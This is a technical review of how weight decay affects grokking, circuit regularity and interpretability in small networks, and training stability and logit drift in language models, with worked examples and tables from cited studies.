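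Memorisation time depended almost entirely on how much of the model's capacity the data filled. According to the fitted formula, random labels take about 37 epochs to memorise when they fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. As models grew, memorisation sped up more than generalisation did. A consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorisation became faster than generalisation. The comparison is imperfect because networks may also memorise while they learn to generalise.

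### What the weight norm controls

Networks with large weights tend to generalise slowly, but large weights also produce large logits. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the effects of weight norm and logit size in a small network that learned modular addition with AdamW. After each training step, Truong rescaled all the weight matrices to hold their total norm at a chosen value. Truong also divided the logits by a fixed temperature before computing the loss, which made them smaller without changing the norm.

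The baseline norm was the norm at which an unconstrained network generalised. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise across 12 seeds, with the average length of the logit vector in brackets.

| Weight norm | Temperature | Modulo 59 | Modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 3,675 (23.9) | 1,775 (31.7) |
| 15% higher | 1 | 12,600 (34.3) | 6,050 (43.0) |
| 15% higher | 1.3 | 6,825 (26.5) | 3,050 (35.1) |
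| 15% higher | 1.5 | 4,700 (23.1) | 2,188 (31.5) |
| 15% higher | 1.7 | 3,450 (20.9) | 1,762 (29.1) |

Raising the norm by 15% more than tripled the time. Restoring the logits to their baseline length while keeping the higher norm removed 83% of the added time for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. Across twelve combinations of norm and temperature, logit length alone explained about 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, and the norm explained only another 1 to 2 percentage points. The temperature barely affected how long the networks took to memorise, so it did not simply speed up all training.

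Truong attributes the delay to softmax saturation. Larger logits push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which leaves less gradient to build the generalising circuit. Softmax collapse is the extreme case, and Truong excluded the runs it affected.

Rescaling the weights at every step might have slowed learning. To check this, Truong continued training from identical saved networks with different fixed norms. For modulus 59, networks held at their current norm took 7,200 further steps to generalise, while those held at a norm 15% higher took about 24,200. Both groups were rescaled in the same way, so the difference came from the norm.

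With squared error, raising the norm by 15% still slowed generalisation, but by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 instead of 3.4. The target values kept the logits near the same size, and the temperature could hardly change them. The larger norm must therefore have slowed generalisation in some other way, which the study does not identify.

The precise percentages come from one type of network, one task and two moduli. A transformer without normalisation layers also generalised sooner at higher temperatures, but its logits were too erratic to calculate similar percentages. Adding the same constant to every logit also changes the length of the logit vector. Truong measured the logits at the moment of generalisation, so the 97% figure is a correlation. The experiments that changed only the temperature are stronger evidence of causation.

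### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. Lyu and colleagues' results fit this suggestion. Without weight decay, their network for addition modulo 97 eventually generalised perfectly, but gradually rather than suddenly.

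However, gradient descent's own bias can be extremely weak. In the two-circuit example without weight decay, c_G grows only in proportion to the square of c_M. The training gap would have to reach about a million before the test gap became positive. Gaps grow logarithmically under gradient flow, so this would never happen in practice. Networks that grok without decay must have generalising circuits with a better start, or some other way to keep learning.

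Using StableMax, Prieto and colleagues found that avoiding softmax collapse can be enough for a network to generalise, even while the weight norm rises. They explain that weight decay produces generalisation only after a delay because changes in the direction of the weights take over once scaling up the logits no longer lowers the total loss. Squared error limits this scaling even without weight decay, which is how they explain why shallow networks trained with squared error can grok without regularisation. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings.

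Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue in *When Data Falls Short* that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential for grokking. They trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 107 to match the output probabilities of a teacher that had learned the same operation modulo 113. The students generalised from only 20% of the data, even without weight decay, and their norms kept rising. But the teacher had already found a general solution, so its outputs may have guided the students towards one. Without a teacher, and with 30% of the data, networks with weight decay grokked, while those without it had not done so after 15,000 iterations. These experiments used StableMax, so softmax collapse is unlikely to explain the difference.

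The rising norms in both studies are compatible with circuit efficiency, because efficiency is the ratio of the logits a circuit produces to the norm it uses, and that ratio can improve while the norm rises. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) calls the L2 norm an insufficient measure of a network's complexity and proposes a measure based on lossy compression.

Ungrokking, in which a network loses a general rule it has already learned when its training set shrinks, is harder to explain without some preference for efficient circuits. Rounding errors can stop a network from learning a general rule, but they don't obviously explain why it would lose one.

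## What small networks look like with and without weight decay

A network can predict new examples correctly and still be very hard to understand. To judge how interpretable it is, researchers can count the neurons or weights that matter for a task, since ten connections are easier to trace than ten thousand. They can also look for regular patterns, such as weights that follow a wave. The most demanding test is to write a description of the computation and check whether it predicts the network's outputs.

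These measures can disagree, because a very regular computation may involve hundreds of neurons. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026), for example, tested a training penalty that makes neighbouring neurons' weights more similar. The penalty concentrated the circuits behind the network's behaviour but did not make individual neurons more selective.

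The best evidence on weight decay comes from networks that learn modular addition, because researchers know in detail how these networks work.

### Addition as rotation

Adding two numbers modulo 7 is like turning the hand of a clock with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6 and 51.4° apart. The hand starts at 0 and turns by the angle of the first number, then by the angle of the second. For 5 + 4, the angles are 257.1° and 205.7°, which add up to 462.9°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 102.9°, the position of 2, which is correct because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

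A network can do the same with sines and cosines:

1. The input weights turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. For 5 these are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43.
2. The middle layers combine them using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9°.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights multiply these two numbers by the cosine and sine of c's angle and add the products. The resulting logit is the cosine of the angle between the hand and c, which is largest when c is the correct answer.

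In step 2 the network has to multiply numbers, although its layers mostly add them. A neuron that squares its input can multiply, because (x + y)² contains the product 2xy. ReLU neurons can approximate the squaring.

The network can also run the same procedure with steps two or three times as large. On a clock with p positions, the number 1 corresponds to k/p of a turn, where k is called the frequency. The logit for answer c at frequency k is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The table gives these logits for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

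| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the smallest logit gap is only 0.38, because the wave is still high next to the correct answer. With all three frequencies, the waves cancel at every wrong answer and the gap is 3.5.

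Modulo 113, a single frequency gives a gap of only 0.0015, so a gap of 10 requires multiplying the wave by about 6,500. One trained network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding these with equal strength gives a smallest gap of 2.4, so multiplying each wave by about 4 is enough.

### Finding the algorithm in a trained network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm by reverse-engineering a small transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, using AdamW with λ = 1. The network memorised the training data early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

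They plotted the network's activations against the two input numbers and saw repeating waves. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the input weights, and later layers used five of those.

They next checked whether the network used these waves to carry out the algorithm. The sines and cosines of the five key frequencies made up almost all of the matrix from the hidden neurons to the logits, and the remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Of the 512 neurons, 433 behaved much like a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

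A weighted sum of five waves explained 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this formula, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which suggests that the unexplained part of the logits was mostly noise.

They also found that removing any one of the key frequencies from the network's computation raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Four networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm but with different key frequencies, three or four each.

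### Clean-up, and training without decay

Knowing the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much earlier versions of the network relied on them. They computed the loss using only those frequencies, and separately the training loss with those frequencies removed. Training divided into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network fitted the training data without using the key frequencies.
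- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training and test losses barely changed, but removing the key frequencies did more and more harm. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly.
- **Clean-up (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The remains of the memorised solution disappeared, the sum of squared weights dropped sharply and the test loss fell.

The network could therefore add before its test accuracy rose, but on new inputs the memorising circuit's output outweighed the correct answer. During clean-up, test accuracy improved and the input and output weights became more concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues attribute the clean-up to weight decay, because the addition circuit can fit the training data with smaller weights than the memorising circuit.

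A comparison run without weight decay memorised the training data and never generalised. Removing the key frequencies did not hurt the network's performance more as training went on, which suggests that the addition circuit never formed.

However, other networks have learned modular arithmetic without decay. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) compared transformers with λ = 0, 1 and 2 on addition modulo 97. Those without decay overfitted for a long time and then slowly generalised, while those with decay generalised within 6,000 steps. Verma also cites work in which a transformer with fixed, uniform attention generalised without decay. The StableMax networks of Prieto and colleagues also generalised without it.

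#### Generalising with less regular weights

Testing whether regular weights come from weight decay or simply from generalising requires networks that generalise without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues trained some using dropout instead, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. All three networks trained with 20% dropout and all three trained with 50% dropout generalised, with test accuracies of about 99.6% or higher.

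The networks trained with dropout had much less regular weights than those trained with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues measured regularity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a few dominate. For the input weights, it was between 0.19 and 0.26 with dropout and between 0.55 and 0.80 in their other generalising networks, which had weight decay. The wave formula also explained less of the dropout networks' logits, between 71% and 89%.

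This is good evidence that weight decay makes weights more regular than generalisation alone requires. But the difference may partly come from dropout itself, which forces a network to keep backup copies of its computations. Nanda and colleagues also suspect that the dropout networks needed more training.

### Changing the strength of decay

Mușat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, trained 100 networks on addition modulo 17 at each of four weight decay strengths. Each network is small enough to draw. It represents each number as a point in a plane, adds the two input points as vectors, and classifies the result with a hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons.

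The points tended to form either a grid or a circle. Both arrangements help because they group pairs with the same answer. The sums of such pairs fall at the same point in a perfect grid, and along one line through the centre when the points form a circle.

Mușat counted the runs that ended in a circle. For each of the other runs, Mușat checked all 153 possible pairs of numbers and counted a flaw if the sum nearest to a pair's own sum had a different answer. The table also gives the average accuracy over all 100 runs, calculated from Mușat's figures.

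| λ | Circles | Test accuracy, circles | Test accuracy, other runs | Test accuracy, all runs | Average flaws, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 18.2% | 18.2% | 102.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 77.4% | 34.8% | 35.2% | 72.7 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 65.9% | 51.6% | 53.3% | 39.6 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 60.4% | 46.7% | 49.2% | 31.6 |

Stronger decay made the arrangements steadily more regular. Accuracy also rose at first, but the most regular networks, at λ = 1.0, were slightly less accurate than those at 0.6. Even the circles were far from perfect, perhaps because a plane has room for only one frequency.

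Mușat attributes the circles to the effect of weight decay on the hidden layer's biases. A ReLU neuron switches on across a line in the plane, and its bias sets how far that line is from the centre. Decay keeps the biases small, so all the lines pass close to the centre and divide the plane into wedges. Training then moves sums with the same answer into the same wedge.

Weight decay also keeps the boundaries between classes wide. Without it, the hidden layer can form narrow boundaries around badly placed points, which then receive little gradient to move them to better positions.

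To test this explanation, Mușat simulated the points without a network, as particles that attract and repel one another. Circles formed in 17 of 100 simulations, and doubling the strength of the force that represents the wedges raised this to 56. Such forces are therefore enough to produce the patterns, but Mușat proposed their formulas instead of deriving them from the network's gradient.

#### A network with wrong labels

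Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a wider network, with 2,000 hidden neurons, on addition modulo 113. They replaced a tenth of the training labels with random numbers, so the network could fit every label only by memorising about 1,000 wrong answers. They used Adam with an L2 penalty at four strengths:

- With λ = 0, it learned all the training labels, right and wrong, but got none of the test examples right.
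- With λ = 0.0001, it learned nearly all the training labels and also generalised almost perfectly.
- With λ = 0.0005, it generalised and dropped the wrong labels.
- With λ = 0.001, training failed.

The network with λ = 0.0001 had learned to add and also memorised the wrongly labelled exceptions. A network can therefore generalise well while containing a memorising circuit, which a researcher would have to explain separately. With the stronger weight decay of λ = 0.0005, fitting the wrong labels no longer reduced the loss enough to offset the added weight penalty.

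In the generalising networks, the weights of most neurons shrank to almost zero. A small number grew, and each of these concentrated on a single frequency. To explain this, Wang and colleagues analysed training while the weights are still small. A neuron has three sets of weights, one for each input number and one for the output. At this stage each frequency evolves almost independently, and the growth of one set is proportional to the product of the other two. If all three have strength x at some frequency and their waves are aligned, then

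dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where C is a constant. A frequency grows only if its strength starts above λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.015, one that starts at 0.02 grows and one that starts at 0.01 shrinks.

This formula also shows that a single frequency can come to dominate even without weight decay. With λ = 0, strengths of 0.02 and 0.01 grow to 1.0 and 0.02 by t = 49, so the larger goes from twice as strong as the smaller to about 50 times as strong. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) had already explained this competition between frequencies. In the experiment without decay, however, the network still memorised, so competition alone was not enough to produce generalisation.

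The formula holds only early in training, because actual growth slows once the network starts to fit its data. In a small test modulo 7, about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of those neurons.

Networks with squared or ReLU activations generalised at suitable decay strengths, while those with tanh, an S-shaped function, generalised poorly. Wang and colleagues point out that tanh lacks a squared term near zero, the term that multiplies the inputs.

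#### The same setting has different effects

The useful range of λ depends heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues needed about 1,000 times as much decay with AdamW as with an L2 penalty in Adam to get similar results. In Verma's AdamW experiments, the threshold for generalising was 0.051 for fully connected networks, about three times the threshold for transformers.

Whether a network generalises at a given λ also depends on the modulus. When trained on 30% of the sums modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues' network never generalised at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. They suggest that a network can memorise a small dataset with small weights, so stronger decay is needed to favour learning addition over memorising. But by Varma and colleagues' argument, λ does not affect which solution needs smaller weights, so the stronger decay may only have sped up the switch from memorising to generalising.

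### Why the maximum margin produces waves

The experiments show that networks often learn waves, but they don't explain why waves are better than the many other ways of fitting the data. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the waves from the maximum-margin principle in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*.

They studied a network with one hidden layer, no biases and squared activations. For inputs a and b, a neuron adds the weights u_a and v_b, squares the result and multiplies it by its output weights w. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the dataset contains every sum, they proved that any maximum-margin solution has two properties:

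- In each neuron, u, v and w are waves with the same frequency, and the offset of w is the sum of the offsets of u and v.
- The network uses every frequency at least once.

The first property follows from the way a neuron multiplies. On average over the dataset, a neuron's contribution to the gap between the correct logit and the average wrong one is a sum over frequencies, and each frequency adds the product of its strengths in u, v and w if the waves are aligned. If the squared strengths must add up to 3, a single frequency with strength 1 in each set of weights gives a product of 1. Splitting the weights equally between two frequencies gives each a strength of 0.71 in each set, and the two products add up to only 0.71, so it is best for each neuron to use one frequency.

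The second property comes from combining neurons. In the modulo 7 example, using all three frequencies gave every wrong answer the same logit. If any frequency were missing, some wrong answers would have higher logits than others, and the smallest gap would shrink.

Morwani and colleagues also constructed weights that fit every sum without being concentrated on a few frequencies, so fitting the data does not require waves. These weights have a smaller margin. The same method also gives regular weights when the network has to compute the parity of k chosen bits among many. The maximum-margin network then ignores the other bits and gives the k chosen bits weights of equal size.

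#### What weight decay adds

The theorem does not involve weight decay, and gradient descent tends to increase the margin without it. Weight decay still matters because training without it may move toward a solution with a smaller margin, or approach the largest-margin solution extremely slowly.

The theorem also does not explain how a network generalises from part of the data, since it assumes that the training set contains every sum. It uses an unusual norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector before adding the results, whereas ordinary weight decay squares each length.

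With this cubic penalty, the trained networks came close to the theoretical margin, and almost every neuron had exactly one frequency. In a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 71 with an ordinary L2 penalty, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power of a neuron's input weights. The waves therefore also appear when the theorem's assumptions don't hold, but they are less pure under ordinary decay.

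Most of Nanda and colleagues' transformers used between three and five of the 56 available frequencies, so the prediction that every frequency appears does not hold for them. These transformers had a different architecture, were trained on part of the data, and used ordinary weight decay at a strength far from zero, whereas the theorem describes the limit as the strength approaches zero.

### When small weights spread a computation out

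A network with a small weight norm can still have many active neurons. Suppose ten hidden neurons carry the same signal, and their output weights to a logit must sum to 1. Using one neuron with a weight of 1 gives a squared norm of 1, while using all ten with weights of 0.1 gives 0.1. If the hidden neurons are fixed, weight decay therefore spreads the computation over all ten.

If the incoming weights are also trained, the result depends on the activation function. In a two-layer ReLU network, splitting a neuron into identical copies changes neither the output nor the penalty, as described earlier. With squared activations, splitting one neuron into two raises the sum of squared weights by 26%, so ordinary weight decay favours fewer, larger neurons. The cubic penalty of Morwani and colleagues is the same either way, so including every frequency adds little to the penalty.

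The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed was sparse in frequencies but not in neurons. It used only five of the 56 frequencies, but 44 of its neurons shared frequency 14. Someone examining those neurons one at a time would find 44 similar waves and understand them only after noticing that they belong together.

Nanda and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, which pushes individual weights to exactly zero, but none of those networks generalised. They speculate that the addition algorithm needs many neurons per frequency, and that weight decay and dropout encourage this while an L1 penalty discourages it. The comparison is imperfect because the L1 penalty passed through Adam's averages whereas weight decay did not, and they tried only three strengths. Still, it suggests that forcing individual weights to zero can prevent a network from finding a regular solution.

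### Evidence from other tasks

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that is trained to compress a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, into two numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each feature is zero 99.9% of the time.

With few training examples, the network memorised them, and their two-number codes formed a regular polygon. The polygon was visible only when the researchers plotted training examples instead of features. With many examples, the network generalised, representing five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignoring the rest. In between, the network had no clear structure, and the test loss rose before falling again, a pattern called double descent.

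In networks with a four-number code, less weight decay made this rise in the test loss larger, and λ = 1 removed it completely. But when Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment independently, he found that the network changed from storing examples to storing features at the same dataset size for all the decay strengths tested. The change depended on how often each feature appeared, and about ten appearances were enough.

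This resembles the prediction that the critical dataset size for grokking does not depend on λ. But these networks used squared error, so the experiment does not test whether decay helps by limiting the growth of logits.

#### Sparse autoencoders in image classifiers

In larger networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a common version, which converts a layer's activations into a longer list of features, keeps only the k largest and reconstructs the original activations from those. Training minimises the reconstruction error. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a red border. A feature that never becomes active is called dead.

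*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, a study presented at ICML 2026, applied this method to 64 small vision transformers trained on traffic signs with different settings. Weight decay affected the autoencoders' behaviour more than any other setting. When only the decay strength varied, the autoencoders changed sharply as it rose past about λ = 0.01, from reusing the same few features to finding a diverse set.

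Across the 64 networks, autoencoders with fewer dead features, and with features that each responded to a single thing, tended to preserve more of the classifier's performance in deep layers. This is the most direct evidence that weight decay can make a network easier to interpret outside arithmetic. But it covers one small architecture and one kind of image, and it shows how well a particular tool works, not whether anyone could explain how the classifiers reach their decisions.

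### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

Even a network trained with weight decay can be hard to explain fully, as the AlgZoo networks show. ARC trained these networks with a small amount of decay to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights alone, and the estimate must be at least as good as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

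| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

For the smallest network, ARC divided all possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the difference between the two logits is a weighted difference between the two inputs. The network is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, the weights on the two inputs should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000. From this mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

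In the largest of the three networks, ARC understood five of the 16 hidden neurons. One tracks the largest number seen before the latest one, and others compute similar maxima with one position left out. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many more strong connections. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that reached 99% accuracy with 22 hidden neurons, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one.

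ARC did not compare these networks with versions trained without decay, so we can't tell whether decay made them easier to understand. But a small amount of decay was not enough to make a 432-weight network transparent. Modular addition may be an unusually favourable case, because its symmetry allows the same wave to describe every input.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Weight decay rarely sets weights to exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix after each AdamW step and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, and in their sparsest networks only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

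They trained these networks on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the loss below a fixed limit. The remaining circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those from an ordinary dense network with the same overall training loss. (The method also limited how many activations could be nonzero, so the sparse weights may not account for the whole difference.)

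The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the network predicts.

Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the average would become too weak in a long list. When they tested the complete network on longer lists, it did fail to produce the second bracket.

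At a fixed network size, making the weights sparser made the circuits smaller but the network worse at predicting code. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. However, sparse training needs far more computation than ordinary training, and Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, describes both problems as unsolved.

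## Normalisation layers and language models

In the networks described so far, growing weights produce growing logits. Large models usually contain normalisation layers, which stop growth in most of their weights from increasing the logits, but the output layer still sets the logits' scale. Language models also differ in that their training text is not separable, so the gaps between many logits have a finite best value. The loss still doesn't stop all the logits from drifting together.

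### Layers whose size does not matter

A normalisation layer rescales a list of activations to a standard size. RMSNorm, a common type in language models, divides the activations by their root mean square. The activations (3, 4) have a root mean square of 3.54, so RMSNorm outputs (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the weights of the preceding layer changes the activations to (6, 8), but RMSNorm still outputs (0.85, 1.13). The preceding layer is therefore scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying its weights by a positive number does not change the network's output.

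In a scale-invariant layer, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the layer's output. Doubling the weights also halves the gradient, since turning them by the same angle now takes a step twice as long.

Such a layer still grows under SGD without weight decay, but for a different reason from before. A step perpendicular to a vector always lengthens it:

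‖w‖² → ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient. This growth doesn't raise the logits, but it makes each later step turn the weights by a smaller angle. If the gradient changes only because the weights grow, step t turns them by about 1/√(2t) radians, whatever the learning rate. The angle is 0.26° at step 25,000 and 0.04° at step one million.

Weight decay stops this slowdown. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, uses an earlier analysis by van Laarhoven to find where decay and growth balance. Decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared norm at each step, and the gradient step adds η²‖g‖². The two are equal when

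‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)

Each step then turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the angle stays at 0.26° for the rest of training. Quadrupling λ doubles the angle. In a scale-invariant layer, stronger weight decay therefore acts like a higher learning rate and does not directly make the network's predictions less confident.

Defazio checked the formula on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with these settings. The ratio of gradient norm to weight norm started at different values across the layers and converged to the predicted value in every layer. Weight decay thus makes the layers learn at similar relative speeds, even though they share one learning rate.

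#### When the learning rate falls

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards zero, which raises the predicted ratio. If η falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the ratio rises tenfold, from 0.045 to 0.45. The weights shrink and their gradients grow, but later than predicted because small steps change the weights slowly. In a language model with 120 million parameters, the gradient norm more than doubled near the end of training.

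Defazio's correction multiplies λ by the current learning rate divided by its maximum, which keeps the predicted ratio constant. On a run of 200 billion tokens, the corrected version of AdamW largely removed the rise in gradients and reached a lower loss. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the problem.

### Why the output layer is different

A language model normally has a final normalisation layer just before its output matrix. With 1,024 hidden dimensions, RMSNorm gives the activation vector h a length of √1,024 = 32. A row of the output matrix with length 1 can produce a logit of at most 32, and doubling the row doubles that limit. Many normalisation layers also multiply each activation by a learned number, called a gain, so larger gains can raise the logits too. The scaling argument therefore still applies to the output matrix and these gains.

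Defazio applies the correction to every linear layer except the output layer, because no normalisation layer follows it. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, also leaves the output layer out, but for a different reason. In Chou's derivation, a layer needs no normalisation after it. Its updates only have to become independent of its current weights, so that they add up like a random walk. The average squared weight norm then settles at

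ηC/(2λ)

where C is the average squared length of an update before multiplication by the learning rate.

This assumption fails in the output layer under cross-entropy. By the scaling argument, enlarging the output matrix lowers the loss on correctly predicted examples, so the updates tend to point in the same direction as the existing weights.

Weights can grow much larger when updates are aligned than when they are independent. Suppose AdamW moves a weight by 0.001 per step, with λ = 0.1. If the steps go up and down at random, the weight's magnitude is typically around √(0.001/0.2) ≈ 0.07. If they all go the same way, it can reach 1/λ = 10, the limit described earlier.

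Chou tested the output layer in a small vision transformer. The layer's norm kept rising towards the end of training when the correction weakened its decay along with the learning rate, but stayed stable with uncorrected decay. This result fits both Chou's explanation and Defazio's, since both treat the output layer as an exception. A better test would use an output layer trained with squared error, because no normalisation follows that layer either, but squared error does not keep falling as outputs grow.

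In a separate experiment, Chou removed the contribution of perpendicular updates to the weight norm, and the vision transformer trained almost exactly as before, reaching 77.15% accuracy instead of 77.45%. Chou takes this as evidence against explanations based on perpendicular gradients. But random updates that are independent of a long weight vector are also almost entirely perpendicular to it, so the result is hard to reconcile with Chou's formula too. The network may not have trained long enough to reach either balance, since Chou found no steady state in a similar run even after 300 epochs.

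### Logits that drift together

Adam can make all the logits drift together because it gives rare tokens disproportionately large updates. In 2022, Google's team training the large language model PaLM reported that drifting output logits caused instability. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced this instability in small models by raising the learning rate. In a transformer with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, the logits became very negative towards the end of training. Without weight decay, the instability occurred at every model size they tested. Adding weight decay prevented it, but only in the larger models.

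The remedy that worked throughout was z-loss, which the PaLM team had used. It adds a penalty on the denominator of the softmax formula:

0.0001 × (log Z)², where Z = Σ_k e^(z_k)

Each log-probability equals the logit minus log Z, so when log Z is zero, the logits equal the log-probabilities. For the earlier logits (2, 0, 0), log Z is 2.24, and subtracting it from each logit gives (−0.24, −2.24, −2.24), where the penalty is zero. If the logits drift to (−98, −100, −100), the cross-entropy is still 0.24, but the penalty is 0.96 and its gradient pushes them back up.

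### Why a harmless shift can ruin a run

Shifting all logits by the same amount does harm only through rounding. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, give an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first class should have a probability of 0.142, but if 128.5 rounds to 128, all eleven classes get 0.091.

The bf16 format rounds this way because its numbers are 1 apart between 128 and 256. They are 4 apart between 512 and 1,024. Subtracting 128 from every logit before rounding would leave 0.5 and 0, which bf16 represents exactly.

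Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested whether rounding causes the failures. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, at a learning rate of 0.1 and without weight decay, and changed only the precision of the output layer:

- With weights, optimiser averages and calculations all in bf16, the loss diverged earliest.
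- With weights stored in fp32 but calculations in bf16, the usual arrangement for large models, it diverged later.
- With everything in fp32, all five runs stayed stable.

The logits also grew in the fp32 runs, so large logits alone did not cause the failure. In the bf16 runs, the difference between the computed logits and fp32 reference values grew by orders of magnitude before the loss rose. Chen and colleagues call these failures time-bomb spikes because a run can look normal for most of its length and then deteriorate permanently.

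This rounding error occurs when the output layer computes the logits, so it is different from softmax collapse, which removes the gradient of a confidently correct class. The corrected softmax of Barron and colleagues therefore did not stop the logits from growing. With everything in bf16, it delayed the failure but did not prevent it.

Weight decay also delayed the failures in preliminary experiments, so Chen and colleagues switched it off. They therefore don't show how much decay would be enough. Their learning rates were far above normal, so the timing of the failures may differ in ordinary runs.

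#### Short spikes and learned gains

Chen and colleagues also studied short spikes in the loss, after which it recovers. These spikes were common in models whose RMSNorm layers had no learned gains. In five pairs of runs that differed only in whether the layers had gains, adding them largely removed the spikes and also removed much of the drift in the logits.

During one spike, a model had to predict the rest of "Commandery" after seeing "Command". It gave the unrelated ending "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on that token was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Skipping the batches that set off spikes only postponed them, which suggests that the problem lay in the weights or the optimiser's averages and not in particular text.

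### Centring the output embeddings

The mean logit equals μ·h, where μ is the average row of the output matrix. Stollenwerk and colleagues remove the drift by subtracting μ from every row after each training step. This keeps the mean logit at zero and leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients of all other weights unchanged. A softer version instead adds 0.0001 times the squared length of μ to the loss as a penalty.

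They compared both versions with three other remedies in models of 16 to 221 million parameters. One was weight decay that removed 0.01% of each weight per step. Another was soft-capping, which keeps each logit z between −30 and 30 by replacing it with 30·tanh(z/30).

The table shows how far the final loss was above the best loss achieved, averaged over seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Lower numbers mean that training worked well across a wider range of learning rates.

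| Parameters | No remedy | Weight decay | z-loss | Soft-capping | Penalty on μ | Centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.306 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 29 million | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 57 million | 0.508 | 0.102 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 109 million | 0.344 | 0.231 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
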